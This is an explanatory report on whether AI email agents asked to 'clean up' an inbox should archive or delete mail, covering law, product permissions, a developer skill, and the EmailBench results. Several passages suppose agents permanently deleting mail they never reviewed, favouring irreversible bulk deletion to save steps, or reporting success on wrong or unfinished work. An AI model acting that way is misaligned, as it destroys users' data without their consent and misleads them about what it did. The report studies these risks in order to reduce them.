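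Even so, trashing thousands of small messages is a poor way to make room. Fifty messages with 7.5 MB attachments take up the same 375 MB as 5,000 messages of 75 KB, and the owner can go through fifty in a few minutes and decide which to delete, which nobody would do with 5,000. The owner could also buy 100 GB of space at the assumed price of $2 a month. That is $24 a year, well below the $350 of expected losses in the example, though the total would exceed $350 after about fifteen years. An agent that learns that the user wants space should look for the largest messages first and ask about those.

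### Privacy and data protection

Someone who breaks into an email account can read everything its owner has kept. Many people's old mail includes passport scans, bank statements, medical letters and private conversations. Archiving keeps all of it in the account, whereas deletion eventually removes it.

The privacy risk can be a strong reason to delete, depending on the message. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody breaks into the account during the next five years. The privacy risk alone would outweigh the $350 of expected losses only if the 5,000 old messages added more than $7,000 to the damage from a break-in. A handful of tax returns and identity documents could easily add that much, but newsletters are very unlikely to.

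Deleting the messages that an agent can discard most confidently does the least for privacy, while the sensitive messages are often ones the owner may need again. The agent can usefully suggest saving a copy of these somewhere safer and then deleting the email, but a vague request to tidy the inbox doesn't authorise it to do so unasked.

Archiving can also harm people other than the owner. A mailbox contains the addresses, medical news and confidences of people who never agreed to have them kept for twenty years, and who can suffer from a break-in too. Considering only what is best for the owner leaves them out.

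Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations in the European Union to limit personal data to what they need for their purposes and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. A company that archives every customer's email forever just because storage is cheap may well break this rule. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who keeps old letters from friends has no such duty.

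The GDPR gives companies a good reason not to keep mail indefinitely, but a weaker reason to let an agent trash it by default. Article 5 also requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss and destruction, so discarding a customer's complaint by mistake could itself be a breach. The company has to decide how long it needs each kind of record, and it can then set a retention policy that deletes archived messages when that period ends. An agent that archives mail leaves this decision to the people responsible for it. Without a retention policy, though, the company may still keep archived mail for longer than the GDPR allows.

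### Lawsuits and the duty to preserve mail

The law can also require people to keep mail. In the United States, a person or company in a lawsuit, or that can reasonably expect one, must preserve relevant evidence, including email. Lawyers usually issue a *litigation hold*, an instruction to stop deleting anything that might matter to the case. The American Association for Justice, an organisation of trial lawyers, lists email among the kinds of electronic information that the federal rules cover.

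Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information, such as email, that it should have preserved, because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be restored or replaced from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. The court can impose the most severe penalties only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. These penalties include telling the jury to assume that the lost mail was unfavourable to the party, or deciding the case against it.

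This requirement of intent dates from December 2015. Before then, several federal appeals courts let a jury draw such a conclusion even when a party had destroyed evidence negligently, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). Allman (2020) quotes a description of the new standard as the amendment's biggest change for electronic information.

A mistaken cleanup by an agent would therefore be unlikely to bring the worst penalties, unless the owner had used the agent as cover for destroying evidence. The owner could still have to explain why an assistant with permission to trash mail had access to the mailbox during a lawsuit. IADC's *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a guide for defence lawyers, points out that courts have excused accidental losses when the party took reasonable steps to prevent them. Telling the agent to leave the relevant mail alone might count as such a step, but it is unclear whether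 that would be enough if the agent ignored the instruction.

The rule doesn't require people to keep everything. In its note, which e-Discovery Team published, the committee that drafted the rule complained that companies had been spending too much effort and money on preservation because they feared severe penalties. Most people aren't expecting a lawsuit and can delete their mail freely.

Still, the duty favours archiving as a default, because the agent usually doesn't know about the dispute. A tenant who has just complained to the landlord about a broken boiler may have good reason to expect a court case, but the agent can't learn that from the instruction "clean up my inbox". Archiving the correspondence doesn't harm the case, while trashing it starts a countdown to permanent deletion that the tenant may not know about.

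### When the user says "delete"

An agent should still follow a clear instruction to delete. If a user writes "delete all the newsletters from 2019", the agent should trash them. Archiving them instead would mislead the user about what is still in the mailbox, especially if the agent then reported that the job was done. Someone who wants a former partner's letters gone, or who shares an account with family members, may have reasons that the agent can't see, and for those messages *k* could be far more than 7 cents.

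When a user asks an agent to delete mail, moving it to the trash is normally enough, since most people who say "delete" probably mean the ordinary Delete button. Trashing also leaves time to correct a mistake. The agent should delete mail permanently only if the user specifically asks for that.

The instruction may still leave open which messages it covers. If the user says "Delete the junk", the user and the agent may disagree about whether a school newsletter counts. The agent can trash the obvious cases and ask about the others. If it can't ask, archiving the doubtful ones is safer, as long as the agent tells the user it has done so.

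### Trashing with a longer recovery window

A user could also let the agent trash mail but allow more time to recover it, which would raise *r* in the formula. If the owner recovers 80% of the wrongly trashed messages instead of 30%, the expected loss in the example falls from $350 to $100, and the break-even cost drops from 7 cents to 2. With a long enough window, trashing could be almost as safe as archiving, and the mail would eventually disappear without anyone having to decide again.

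A longer recovery window helps only if the owner notices the loss before it closes. Extending it from 30 to 60 days won't save a receipt the owner needs at tax time ten months later, or a letter the owner never saw. A longer window also delays the benefits of deletion, because trashed messages still take up storage and an intruder can still read them.

An Exchange administrator can lengthen the window, for example by keeping Deleted Items for a year. The owner of a personal Gmail account can't change the 30-day limit, but an agent could get much the same effect by archiving the messages under a label with the date of the cleanup. After a year, the owner could look through whatever is still there and trash it. By then most people will have filed a tax return and renewed their insurance at least once, and will have had reason to look for the related papers.

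## What do current assistants do when told only to clean up an inbox?

No published benchmark seems to measure how often today's assistants archive mail rather than trash it when a user asks only for a clean inbox. Their makers do publish which actions an assistant can take on mail and which of them need the user's approval. Anthropic's assistant Claude can trash Gmail messages but has no tool for permanently deleting them, and it normally asks before it changes anything in the mailbox. OpenAI's ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its permissions guide whether archiving or trashing a message counts as low-risk. Some developer tools let an agent permanently delete 100 messages with a single command.

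| | Ways to discard mail | Permanent deletion | Approval by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude's Gmail connector** | Archive, trash, mark as spam | No | Before every change, except in Auto mode |
| **Claude Duet** | Connected apps and a web browser | Not through the Gmail connector | Before deleting information |
| **ChatGPT with Gmail** | Whatever the account or workspace allows | Only with Google's broadest mail permission | Before some higher-risk actions; ChatGPT refuses others |
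| **A Gmail skill for developers** | Archive, trash, bulk delete | Yes, up to 100 messages at a time | Before bulk deletion |

Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and other assistants may have different limits, so users shouldn't assume that what holds for Claude holds for them.

### Claude in Gmail

Claude works on Gmail through a *connector*, a set of tools that links it to another service. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the connector's page in Claude's directory, lists 24 tools. Two of them, trash_message and trash_thread, move mail to Trash, and none permanently deletes it. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* also reports that Claude can trash or archive mail but can't permanently delete it. The owner of a personal account therefore has the usual 30 days to recover messages that Claude trashes by mistake.

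The list has no archive tool, so Claude presumably archives mail by removing the INBOX label with unlabel_message or unlabel_thread. A model has to know how Gmail works to see that unlabel_message can archive a newsletter, while the purpose of trash_message is clear from its name. Current models very likely know this, but the names could still affect which tool they use. Anthropic could test this by adding a tool called archive_message and comparing the results.

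The only search tool, search_threads, returns whole conversations, and trash_thread can discard one in a single call. This makes no difference for most newsletters. But if the last message from a landlord says "Thanks, have a nice weekend", an agent that judges the conversation by that message could trash two years of correspondence about the flat.

Two other tools could do harm in a cleanup without deleting any mail:

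- Marking a newsletter as spam takes it out of the inbox and out of ordinary searches. In a work account this can be worse than trashing, because the administrator's restore tool doesn't bring back spam.
- Deleting a label leaves the messages in place but removes the grouping. An agent that tidies up old labels might delete "Tax 2024", which the restore tool doesn't bring back either.

Claude has a tool to unmark spam but none with a name like "untrash". Trash is also a Gmail label, so the label tools might remove a message from it, but the directory page lists only the tools' names. Users will probably have to restore trashed mail themselves.

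#### What needs approval

Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that the connector's settings divide the tools into two groups. Claude can use the read-only tools without asking. The "Write/delete tools" are set to "Needs approval" by default, and users can change this to "Always allow" or "Block".

With these defaults, a user who types "clean up my inbox" learns from the first approval request whether Claude is going to archive or trash the mail. Nothing has happened yet at that point, so the user can refuse and say which they want.

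In Claude's settings, a user can set the two tools that trash mail and the two that mark it as spam to "Block", and leave the label tools on. Claude can then archive mail but probably can't trash it. Google's permission scopes can't separate archiving from trashing in this way. The label tools might also accept Gmail's Trash label, so it's worth testing the setup on an unimportant message first.

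Auto mode is an exception to the default. The assistant acts without asking unless an automated check flags an action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions" and doesn't list the actions it treats as risky. Trashing one old newsletter isn't ordinarily considered risky, so if the check assesses each action separately, it could let the assistant trash 4,000 emails, including a contract mistaken for a newsletter.

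In an earlier version of the same help page, Anthropic wrote that each action needed explicit approval by default and made no exception for Auto mode. People who connected Gmail then may not know that there is now a mode without approval requests. To approve every action, they can choose Manual mode or set the tool to "Always ask" where Claude offers that option. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans decide whether members can turn off the requests for certain actions.

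Large cleanups give people a strong reason to turn off approval prompts. Judging by their names, Claude's trash and label tools handle one message or conversation at a time. If Claude asks about each of 4,000 newsletters and the user needs three seconds per answer, answering takes three hours and 20 minutes. Most users would probably choose "Always allow" long before that, and from then on they wouldn't see whether Claude had chosen to archive or trash a message until it had already acted.

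#### What Claude can see before it decides

How well Claude can sort mail also depends on how much of it Claude can read. According to the earlier version of the help page, Claude could see only the metadata of Gmail attachments, so it could have had trouble telling a signed lease from an estate agent's brochure if both arrived as PDFs with two-line messages. Claude can now open attachments of up to about 12 MB each, although in chat the user also has to turn on code execution and file creation.

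Anthropic also warns that performance may vary for large mailboxes and that Google's limits on requests apply. A cleanup of 6,000 messages might stop partway, leaving some of the newsletters in the inbox. The user can ask Claude to continue later, but if it was trashing messages rather than archiving them, the 30 days before permanent deletion will already have started for the first batch.

These limits apply only to Anthropic's Gmail connector. Claude's directory also offers other mail connectors, such as one for Zoho Mail, and Anthropic says it doesn't control which tools outside developers provide and can't verify that those tools won't change. The same request could therefore have different consequences in two mail accounts connected to Claude.

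### Claude in Outlook and in the browser

Anthropic comes closest to recommending archiving in its instructions for Claude in Outlook. When a user asks what needs attention, Claude sorts the unread mail into three groups. The first contains things the user has to do, each with a one-line reason. The second contains things Claude can handle, such as scheduling requests, for which it drafts replies. The third is what Anthropic calls "noise you can archive".

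That third group is roughly the mail that a cleanup would remove, and Anthropic suggests archiving it. The wording also leaves the archiving to the user. But this is a description of a sorting feature, not a rule for the model's behavior, so Claude could still do something else when told to clean up.

Claude can also reach Outlook through a separate Microsoft 365 connector. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), this connector could only search and read mail until July 2026, when Anthropic added tools to draft, send and organise it. Claude can't move messages through the connector until an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's system for managing sign-ins, accepts the wider permissions and an administrator also enables the tools for the organisation.

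"Organise" could mean filing, archiving or deleting. Microsoft's permissions don't show which is meant, because the one that lets an application file mail also lets it delete mail permanently. Companies that enable these tools should check the individual actions rather than rely on the word in the announcement.

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude operate web pages, isn't limited to the connectors' tools. In principle, an agent that works in the browser can click any button its user can, including "Delete forever" and "Empty Trash now" in Gmail.

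Users of the extension choose between three modes, according to Anthropic's permissions guide. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, it reviews each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks when necessary. In Skip mode, it doesn't ask, and nothing automatically checks what it does. Skip mode gives users who make a vague cleanup request the least protection of any arrangement Anthropic describes, because no tool list or approval request prevents the model from clicking "Delete forever".

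In November 2025, Anthropic also gave the extension a feature that lets users approve a plan once, after which Claude carries out the whole job within the approved limits. This suits a cleanup better than 4,000 separate approval requests. If the plan names the action, as in "archive newsletters older than two years", the user can correct it before anything happens. If it only repeats the request, as in "clean up old newsletters", the user can't see whether Claude will archive or delete the mail.

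### Claude Duet

Claude Duet is an agent that works on tasks while its user is away. Anthropic opened a research preview of it to Pro and Max subscribers on 21 October 2026. Duet has a computer and browser in the cloud, and any apps the user has connected to Claude are also connected to Duet.

Duet asks for approval before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. The request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background, so Duet should also ask before it deletes anything during a weekly inbox cleanup.

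Moving a message to Trash probably counts as "deleting information", since Gmail will erase it after 30 days, but archiving deletes nothing. If Anthropic applies the rule this way, Duet can archive mail without interrupting its user but has to wait for an answer before trashing it. That would make archiving the easier option for an agent that works unattended. But Anthropic may apply the rule differently, for example by treating Trash as reversible and having Duet ask only before permanent deletion.

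It's also unclear how often Duet has to ask before deleting mail. Payments and account creation need approval every time. Help Net Security doesn't list deletion as another example, so a user might be able to approve deletions once for a whole cleanup.

An automated check, run outside the model doing the work, assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. This should catch an agent that starts paying bills when its user asked for a tidy inbox. It can't do much about the choice between archiving and trashing, because both fit the request "clean up my inbox" and the user may not have had either in mind.

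### ChatGPT and its dots

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps such as Gmail. Unless the user, the workspace or the app has a different setting, ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking. The other settings make it ask before everything, let it read freely but ask before making changes, or let it carry out every supported action without asking.

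An action may need further review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email and "creating, editing, or deleting a file or record". They don't include archiving or trashing a message, and the criteria give no clear answer:

- Archiving is easy to undo, at least in Gmail, and exposes nothing. It does change something in another service, but so does every action in a connected mailbox.
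- Trashing is just as easy to undo on the first day. After 30 days in a personal Gmail account, it's impossible. An email could also count as a "record".

A user with the default setting therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT will ask before it trashes 4,000 messages. It might rate each one as low-risk and continue, or it might stop for approval. It might also refuse, since OpenAI says ChatGPT may deny some higher-risk actions without offering the user a choice. Someone who wants to see the plan first can choose one of the two stricter settings.

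Users can grant broader permission when they approve a single action. Besides the options to allow or deny it, they may see a button that approves it along with future low-risk actions in the same account. Some owners of personal accounts also see "Always allow", which covers supported future actions. A user who clicks either button for the first newsletter may not see another request, even if the next message is a tax return.

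#### Permissions in workplaces

OpenAI lets administrators at organisations that use Google Workspace switch individual Google actions on or off, and ChatGPT requests only the permissions that the enabled actions need. Without the broadest Gmail permission, ChatGPT can't permanently delete messages directly, but it could still move them to the trash if OpenAI offers that action and the administrator hasn't switched it off.

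With Microsoft accounts, what ChatGPT can do depends more on its own settings. An administrator approving ChatGPT's access to Microsoft apps has to accept or cancel the whole request, because the confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions. OpenAI says this approval doesn't switch on any actions in ChatGPT, which the workspace's owners and administrators have to do separately. That second step matters because the Microsoft permission for filing mail also covers permanent deletion.

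#### Dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced *dots*, agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users set the goal, choose which apps to connect and decide which actions the dot may take by itself. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can bring results back for review.

A user who sets up a dot can therefore say that it may archive mail but not trash it, though few are likely to think of this if their goal is just "keep my inbox under control". A dot with that goal also has to choose between archiving and trashing repeatedly. An assistant that wrongly trashes 1% of important mail in a single cleanup does limited harm, but one that does so every week for a year will also lose about 1% of the important mail that arrives during that year.

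OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide in December 2026. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes them as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. If a dot offered to clean up an inbox in the same way, it wouldn't have even a vague request from the user to interpret, so it would need to say what will happen to the messages when it asks for approval.

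#### What an agent did when told to delete

In autumn 2025, Clean Email, a company that sells inbox-cleaning software, ran a small trial of the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, using real mail in a Gmail account. Atlas took about 45 seconds to find 67 calendar invitations. When the tester asked it to delete those older than one month, it selected 63 and moved them to Trash.

When told to delete old calendar invitations, Atlas used the ordinary Delete button. But this was a single run with a precise instruction, and these are among the safest messages to discard, so it is weak evidence of how the same agent would handle 6,000 mixed messages if told to "clean up".

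### Permanent deletion in developer tools

People who build their own agents can give them more dangerous tools than Claude's connector has. SkillsMP, a directory of *skills*, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent to do a certain kind of task, lists one for Gmail. SkillsMP's *gmail* describes three ways to remove a message from the inbox:

- modify_email archives a message by removing its INBOX label.
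- delete_email moves a message to Trash, unless the agent sets an option to delete it permanently.
- bulk_delete_emails permanently deletes every message that matches a search, up to a limit of 50 by default and 100 at most.

The archive and trash tools work on one message at a time and are reversible by default. Only the permanent-delete tool can handle many messages at once, and its deletions can't be undone. To remove 4,000 newsletters, an agent has to make 4,000 calls if it archives or trashes them but only 40 if it permanently deletes them. Minimizing the number of calls therefore favors permanent deletion, even if the user never mentioned deleting anything.

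The agent has to give a reason for each bulk deletion, and the user sees it when deciding whether to approve. This is a useful precaution, but the same model chooses the messages and writes the reason. If it has misclassified receipts as advertising, the reason will probably describe them as old advertising too. The user would need to see the messages, or at least their senders and subjects, to notice the mistake.

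The model may also delete messages it hasn't seen. The skill's search tool returns at most 50 results, but one bulk deletion can remove 100. An agent could check 50 promotional emails, find nothing important, and then delete those and 50 more it never looked at.

The example searches in the skill add to the risk. One matches promotional mail older than 30 days, which is fairly safe. Another matches all unread inbox mail older than 14 days. An agent that followed this example would permanently delete a letter about a rent increase if the user hadn't opened it by then. A third matches old mail from a "noreply" address, which shops often use for receipts and order confirmations.

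Actlys, a platform for AI agents, documents separate commands for moving a Gmail conversation to Trash, restoring it and permanently deleting it. Each example in the documentation names a single conversation. An agent with these commands can reverse its own mistakes while the messages are still in Trash, which makes it more useful after a bad cleanup than an agent that can only move messages there.

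### What EmailBench measured

Only tests can show what assistants actually do, since the makers' documents describe their capabilities. The most detailed recent test for email is *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark with 206 tasks in 16 categories. It tested eight configurations of language models, each with the same simulated mailbox and 46 tools for mail, calendars, contacts and other office work. The mailbox has 65 invented messages, with names and themes from the energy company Enron, whose real emails became public during an investigation.

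Each model received a request and had up to 15 rounds of tool calls to carry it out. Singh and colleagues scored the result using automated checks for specific facts, such as whether a folder existed, and a second language model, which graded the answer and a shortened record of the tool calls. The two scores counted equally when both were available. To pass, a model needed an average of at least 0.5 and had to meet every requirement marked as critical.

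The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, and the other configurations passed between 20.9% and 29.6%. Yet 99.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tool calls ran without an error. A call can succeed technically and still move the wrong message, so an agent's report that all its actions succeeded is poor evidence that it has cleaned up the right mail.

These figures probably understate what assistants could do by the end of 2026. Singh and colleagues ran the models in May, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer ones. Some tasks were also impossible, for example because they needed tools that the models didn't have. The results still help show where agents go wrong.

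#### The cleanup tasks

Nine of the 206 tasks are about cleaning up an inbox. GPT-5.5 with reasoning passed the most, five, while Sonnet 4.5 passed four and GPT-5.4 without reasoning passed only one. With nine tasks and a single run of each, the ranking means little. The method Singh and colleagues use to estimate uncertainty in their overall scores gives overlapping ranges here, about 27% to 81% for the best result and 2% to 44% for the worst.

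In one of these tasks, the user asks for three new folders, "Action Required", "FYI Only" and "Automated". The agent has to move messages from automated senders to "Automated", then important messages to "Action Required", then the remaining unread mail to "FYI Only". It mustn't touch sent mail.

Sonnet 4.5 made 29 tool calls and used all 15 rounds without finishing. It created the three folders and moved some of the mail, then listed messages again and created the same folders again. In its last message, it said it would continue fetching the inbox. All six computer checks passed because the folders existed and enough of the right messages had moved, but the model acting as judge gave a failing grade because the task was incomplete.

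The simulation may partly explain this behavior. Lists of messages in EmailBench always show the original mailbox, so an agent that moves a newsletter and then checks the inbox will still find it there. An out-of-date listing could cause a similar problem in a real account. Repeating an archive command is harmless, but an agent that concludes the trash isn't working and tries permanent deletion could do a lot of harm.

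#### What it leaves out

EmailBench doesn't test whether an agent archives or deletes when the user hasn't said which. Its published cleanup example specifies where each message should go. The agents have tools for deleting a message and for moving it to another folder, including the Archive folder. Unlike in the Gmail skill above, only the moving tool has a version that handles many messages at once, so deleting many messages takes more effort than filing them.

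The benchmark's software includes a check for deleted items, but none of the 206 tasks uses it. The check also wouldn't catch excessive deletion, because it tests whether an agent has deleted at least a certain number of items, so an agent that deleted the whole mailbox would pass. The judge model's available criteria include avoiding destructive actions that nobody requested, but Singh and colleagues don't report separate results for that criterion.

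The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, since each task consists of one request with no follow-up. This is reasonable for most of the benchmark's requests, but asking "Should I archive these or delete them?" may be the best response to a vague cleanup request. A benchmark with no user to answer would score that question as a failure.

EmailBench offers some indirect evidence about what people want. Singh and colleagues chose its topics using figures on what users had asked an experimental Outlook agent to do. The ten most common requests included organising the inbox into folders, setting up filters and prioritising incoming mail, but not deleting mail. This fits the view that most people who want a cleaner inbox want order rather than fewer messages. However, the researchers don't know how the figures were collected, and some of the "organising" requests could have been requests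 to delete.

Judging by Singh and colleagues' comparison, other benchmarks of office work don't fill the gap. OfficeBench has 300 tasks and AppWorld has 750, but both cover many kinds of apps and score whether the agent completed the task. ClawsBench, from 2026, is the only one in the comparison that also scores safety, but it has just 44 tasks across five simulated services, so not many can involve deleting mail.

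### What a test of the choice would need

A useful test would start with a mailbox in which the experimenters know which messages the owner will need later. It could contain 6,000 messages, mostly newsletters, with a few contracts, receipts and unread letters. The experimenters would give the agent a request such as "clean up my inbox", then check whether it had left, archived, trashed or permanently deleted each message.

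The score has to depend on more than the state of the inbox. In the earlier example, an owner later wants ten of 5,000 old messages, one newsletter and nine others, and notices 30% of wrongly trashed messages in time. Three agents could each empty that inbox:

| | Messages left in the inbox | Wanted messages lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Archives everything** | 0 | 0 |
| **Trashes newsletters, archives the rest** | 0 | 0.7 |
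| **Trashes everything** | 0 | 7 |

A benchmark that checks only whether the inbox is empty would give all three full marks.

Deleting and archiving should be equally convenient. If the agent can delete 100 messages at once but has to archive them one by one, the experiment partly measures the model's tendency to choose the action with fewer steps. The experimenters could give every action a single and a bulk version, then vary the convenience deliberately to see how much it matters. They could also vary the names, offering archiving as archive_message in some runs and as the removal of a label in others.

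A test would also need to vary the request. "Free up some space" gives the assistant a reason to delete, "help me get to inbox zero" gives it a reason to archive, and "clean up" gives it neither. An assistant that trashes mail equally often after all three isn't adjusting to what the user wants. Some of the test mailboxes could be nearly full, since a good assistant might notice and ask whether storage is the problem.

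A simulated user should be available to answer such questions. The experimenters could count the questions and deduct a little from the agent's score for each one, so that it can't score well by asking about every message. They should run the test both with and without approval requests, because a user who refuses every bad action would hide the model's tendency to choose such actions.

Finally, the test needs many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same request. By the usual statistical standards, experimenters would need about 200 runs of each agent to distinguish one that trashes mail in 10% of cleanups from one that does so in 20%. Permanent deletion may be rarer, so measuring it would take more runs. If an agent permanently deletes nothing in nine cleanups, its true rate of permanent deletion could still be as high as 28%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take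 about 300 cleanups with no permanent deletions.

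## What changes when the agent also unsubscribes or sets up filters?

Archiving and trashing only move messages within the user's mailbox. Unsubscribing sends an email or a web request to someone outside it, and the mail provider can't take that request back, so there is no recovery window. A filter works inside the mailbox but keeps acting on new mail after the cleanup, so one wrong guess by the agent can discard messages for years.

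An agent still has a good reason to consider both. Trashing 4,000 newsletters does nothing about the ones that will arrive next week.

### How an unsubscribe request reaches the sender

Many newsletters include unsubscribe instructions in their *headers*, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. *The Use of URLs as Meta-Syntax for Core Mail List Commands* (Neufeld and Baer, 1998) defined the List-Unsubscribe header, which gives an email address, a web address, or both. If the header gives an email address, the agent can unsubscribe by sending a message there, typically with "unsubscribe" as the subject. The standard requires mail programs to let the user confirm first, for example by preparing the message and leaving the user to send or discard it.

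The web addresses caused trouble. Spam filters often fetch every address in a message's headers, and a sender can't tell these automatic visits from real clicks. To avoid removing people by accident, senders put a confirmation page behind the link. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, described a method that doesn't need this page:

1. The sender adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, with the fixed text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". The web address in the first header has to identify both the recipient and the list.
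2. The sender signs both headers with DKIM, a digital signature that lets the receiving server check which domain signed the message.
3. Once the user agrees, the mail program sends the fixed text to the web address as a POST request, the kind a browser uses to submit a form. A spam filter that merely fetches the address sends a GET request, so the sender can tell the two apart.
4. The sender takes the recipient off the list without asking anything else.

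The unsubscribe request contains no password or cookies, so anyone with access to the message can unsubscribe its recipient. An agent can therefore do this if it can read the headers and make web requests.

Levine and Herkula forbid mail programs from sending the unsubscribe request without the user's consent, but they don't specify when or how a program should get it. Someone who clicks "Unsubscribe" has clearly consented. Asking an assistant to "clean up my inbox" is much weaker evidence of consent, since a user may want the old newsletters out of the way and still want next month's.

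Anthropic's list of tools for Claude's Gmail connector doesn't include one for unsubscribing. It does include send_message, which Claude could use to send an unsubscribe email if it knows the right address.

### When the agent has to open a link

If a newsletter doesn't have these headers, the agent has to find the unsubscribe link in the message body and open it in a browser. The page may complete the request at once, ask for confirmation or show a menu of mailing lists. If the agent reports success as soon as the page opens, the user may still be subscribed. Ticking "unsubscribe from everything" may also remove the user from lists they wanted to stay on.

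In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act limits what an unsubscribe page can ask for. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act, which covers commercial email. Senders can't charge a fee, request personal details beyond an email address, or make people do more than send a reply or visit a single web page. They can offer a menu of options, but it must include a way to stop all their marketing. An agent that meets a page asking for a phone number should therefore stop and tell the user.

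An unsubscribe link has to work for only 30 days after the message goes out. An agent clearing out mail more than two years old should therefore use the link in the sender's newest message instead of the first one it finds. It should also leave links in forwarded newsletters alone. If a friend forwarded the message, the link probably still identifies the friend, and using it would cancel the friend's subscription.

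### Which mistakes can subscribing again repair?

If the agent leaves a list that the user wanted, the user can usually sign up again. Neufeld and Baer defined a List-Subscribe header for this, partly for people who leave a list while on holiday. But the user first has to notice that the newsletter has stopped coming, which is easy to overlook. Some lists have a public archive where the user can read the missed issues, but that won't help with an offer or registration deadline that has passed.

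The user may also lose notices that came through the same list as the advertising. CAN-SPAM offers some protection, because most of its rules don't apply to "transactional or relationship" messages, such as order confirmations and notices of product recalls or account changes. A shop can keep sending these after a customer opts out of its marketing.

The protection is weaker when one message contains both advertising and a notice. The FTC describes an email with the subject line "Your Account Statement" that opens with discounts and mentions only at the end when the customer's order will arrive. It considers this most likely a commercial message, so a shop that honours the opt-out would have to stop sending messages like it. Subscribing again brings back future notices but doesn't help a customer who has already missed the delivery.

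If the agent sends an unsubscribe request to a spammer, subscribing again doesn't undo the harm. The request is a strong hint that the address is valid, as Levine and Herkula acknowledge, and the agent can't take that information back. They add that spammers have simpler ways to find out, such as checking whether the recipient loads the images in a message. The extra harm is probably small, but the agent has little to gain by answering spam. BYU-Idaho tells people not to click links in suspicious messages, and an agent can follow the same rule.

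Levine and Herkula also say that mail programs shouldn't offer one-click unsubscription for messages without the required DKIM signature. Agents could follow the same rule, but a valid signature shows only which domain signed the message, and spammers can sign mail with domains they own.

### How long senders have to comply

Under CAN-SPAM, a sender has 10 business days to honour an opt-out. After that, each marketing email can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The sender also can't sell or pass on the address, except to a company it has hired to help it comply with the law.

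Gmail gives bulk senders, those that have sent about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, a shorter period to honor unsubscribe requests. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists 48 hours in its table of requirements but elsewhere only recommends it. A sender that takes longer loses access to Google's help with delivery problems, a fairly mild penalty. These rules don't cover mail sent to Workspace accounts, and Google requires one-click unsubscribe only for marketing and promotional messages.

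A newsletter that arrives the day after the agent unsubscribed therefore doesn't show that the request failed. An agent that assumes it failed might mark the newsletter as spam or set up a filter to trash it, when waiting two weeks would have been enough.

Marking newsletters as spam can also affect other people. Google tells bulk senders to keep spam reports below 0.1% of messages and never let them reach 0.3%, because a high rate makes their mail less likely to reach inboxes. If many agents used the spam button to tidy up, people who wanted the same newsletters could find them in their spam folders.

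### The unsubscribe tools in Gmail and Outlook

Gmail has two slightly different unsubscribe tools. The first is a button next to the sender's name in an open message. According to Google's *Unsubscribe from an email*, it may remove the user from only one of the sender's lists. If the sender requires users to unsubscribe on its website, Gmail shows "Go to website" instead.

The second is the "Manage subscriptions" page, which Google announced in July 2025 in *Manage email subscriptions from a single location in Gmail*. It lists the user's subscriptions, with the most frequent senders first. According to Google's *Manage your subscriptions in Gmail*, unsubscribing there applies to all of a sender's active lists, and Gmail puts any new mail from that sender in Spam. Taken literally, this includes order confirmations. A banner on each message explains why it is in Spam, and the user can click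 "Report not spam" to move the sender's mail back to the inbox. Until then, an ordinary search won't find it.

Google advises people to review all of a sender's messages before they unsubscribe. An agent can do this quickly, and if it finds receipts among them, using the unsubscribe button on a single newsletter is safer.

Outlook.com has a similar page under Settings. Microsoft identifies subscriptions from message headers after filtering out junk, and the user can unsubscribe from a list or block its sender. In 2025, Microsoft also began offering to unsubscribe users when they report a message as junk, if the sender supports unsubscribing (Microsoft, *Outlook*, 2025).

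Neither company's instructions mention any change to mail that has already arrived. After an agent unsubscribes from a list, the old newsletters are presumably still in the inbox, and the agent has to archive or trash them separately. Outlook's phone app may offer to delete them. In *How to Undo Unsubscribe Action on outlook.com*, forum user bubby963 (2024) describes accidentally unsubscribing from a domain and then repeatedly seeing a large button to delete its old messages, with no way to remove the button.

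Some Outlook users have also had trouble resubscribing. In the support thread *Add or re-subscribe to a subscription in "new" Outlook settings?* (2024), a user who had unsubscribed by accident signed up again on the sender's website, but the confirmation email never arrived. The sender's records showed it was still sending mail. The user suspected that Outlook was blocking it and eventually had the messages sent to another account. Another person reported the same problem and found no option to remove a sender from Outlook's list of past subscriptions. These are only a few accounts from 2024, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem since. Still, it makes sense to test unsubscribing and resubscribing with an unimportant newsletter before letting an agent unsubscribe from dozens.

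### Filters for mail that hasn't arrived

A filter is a standing rule that applies an action to every new message that meets certain conditions. In Gmail, it can label, archive, delete, star or forward incoming mail, according to Google's *Create rules to filter your emails*. An agent can read a newsletter before trashing it, but when it creates a filter, it decides what happens to messages that haven't been written yet.

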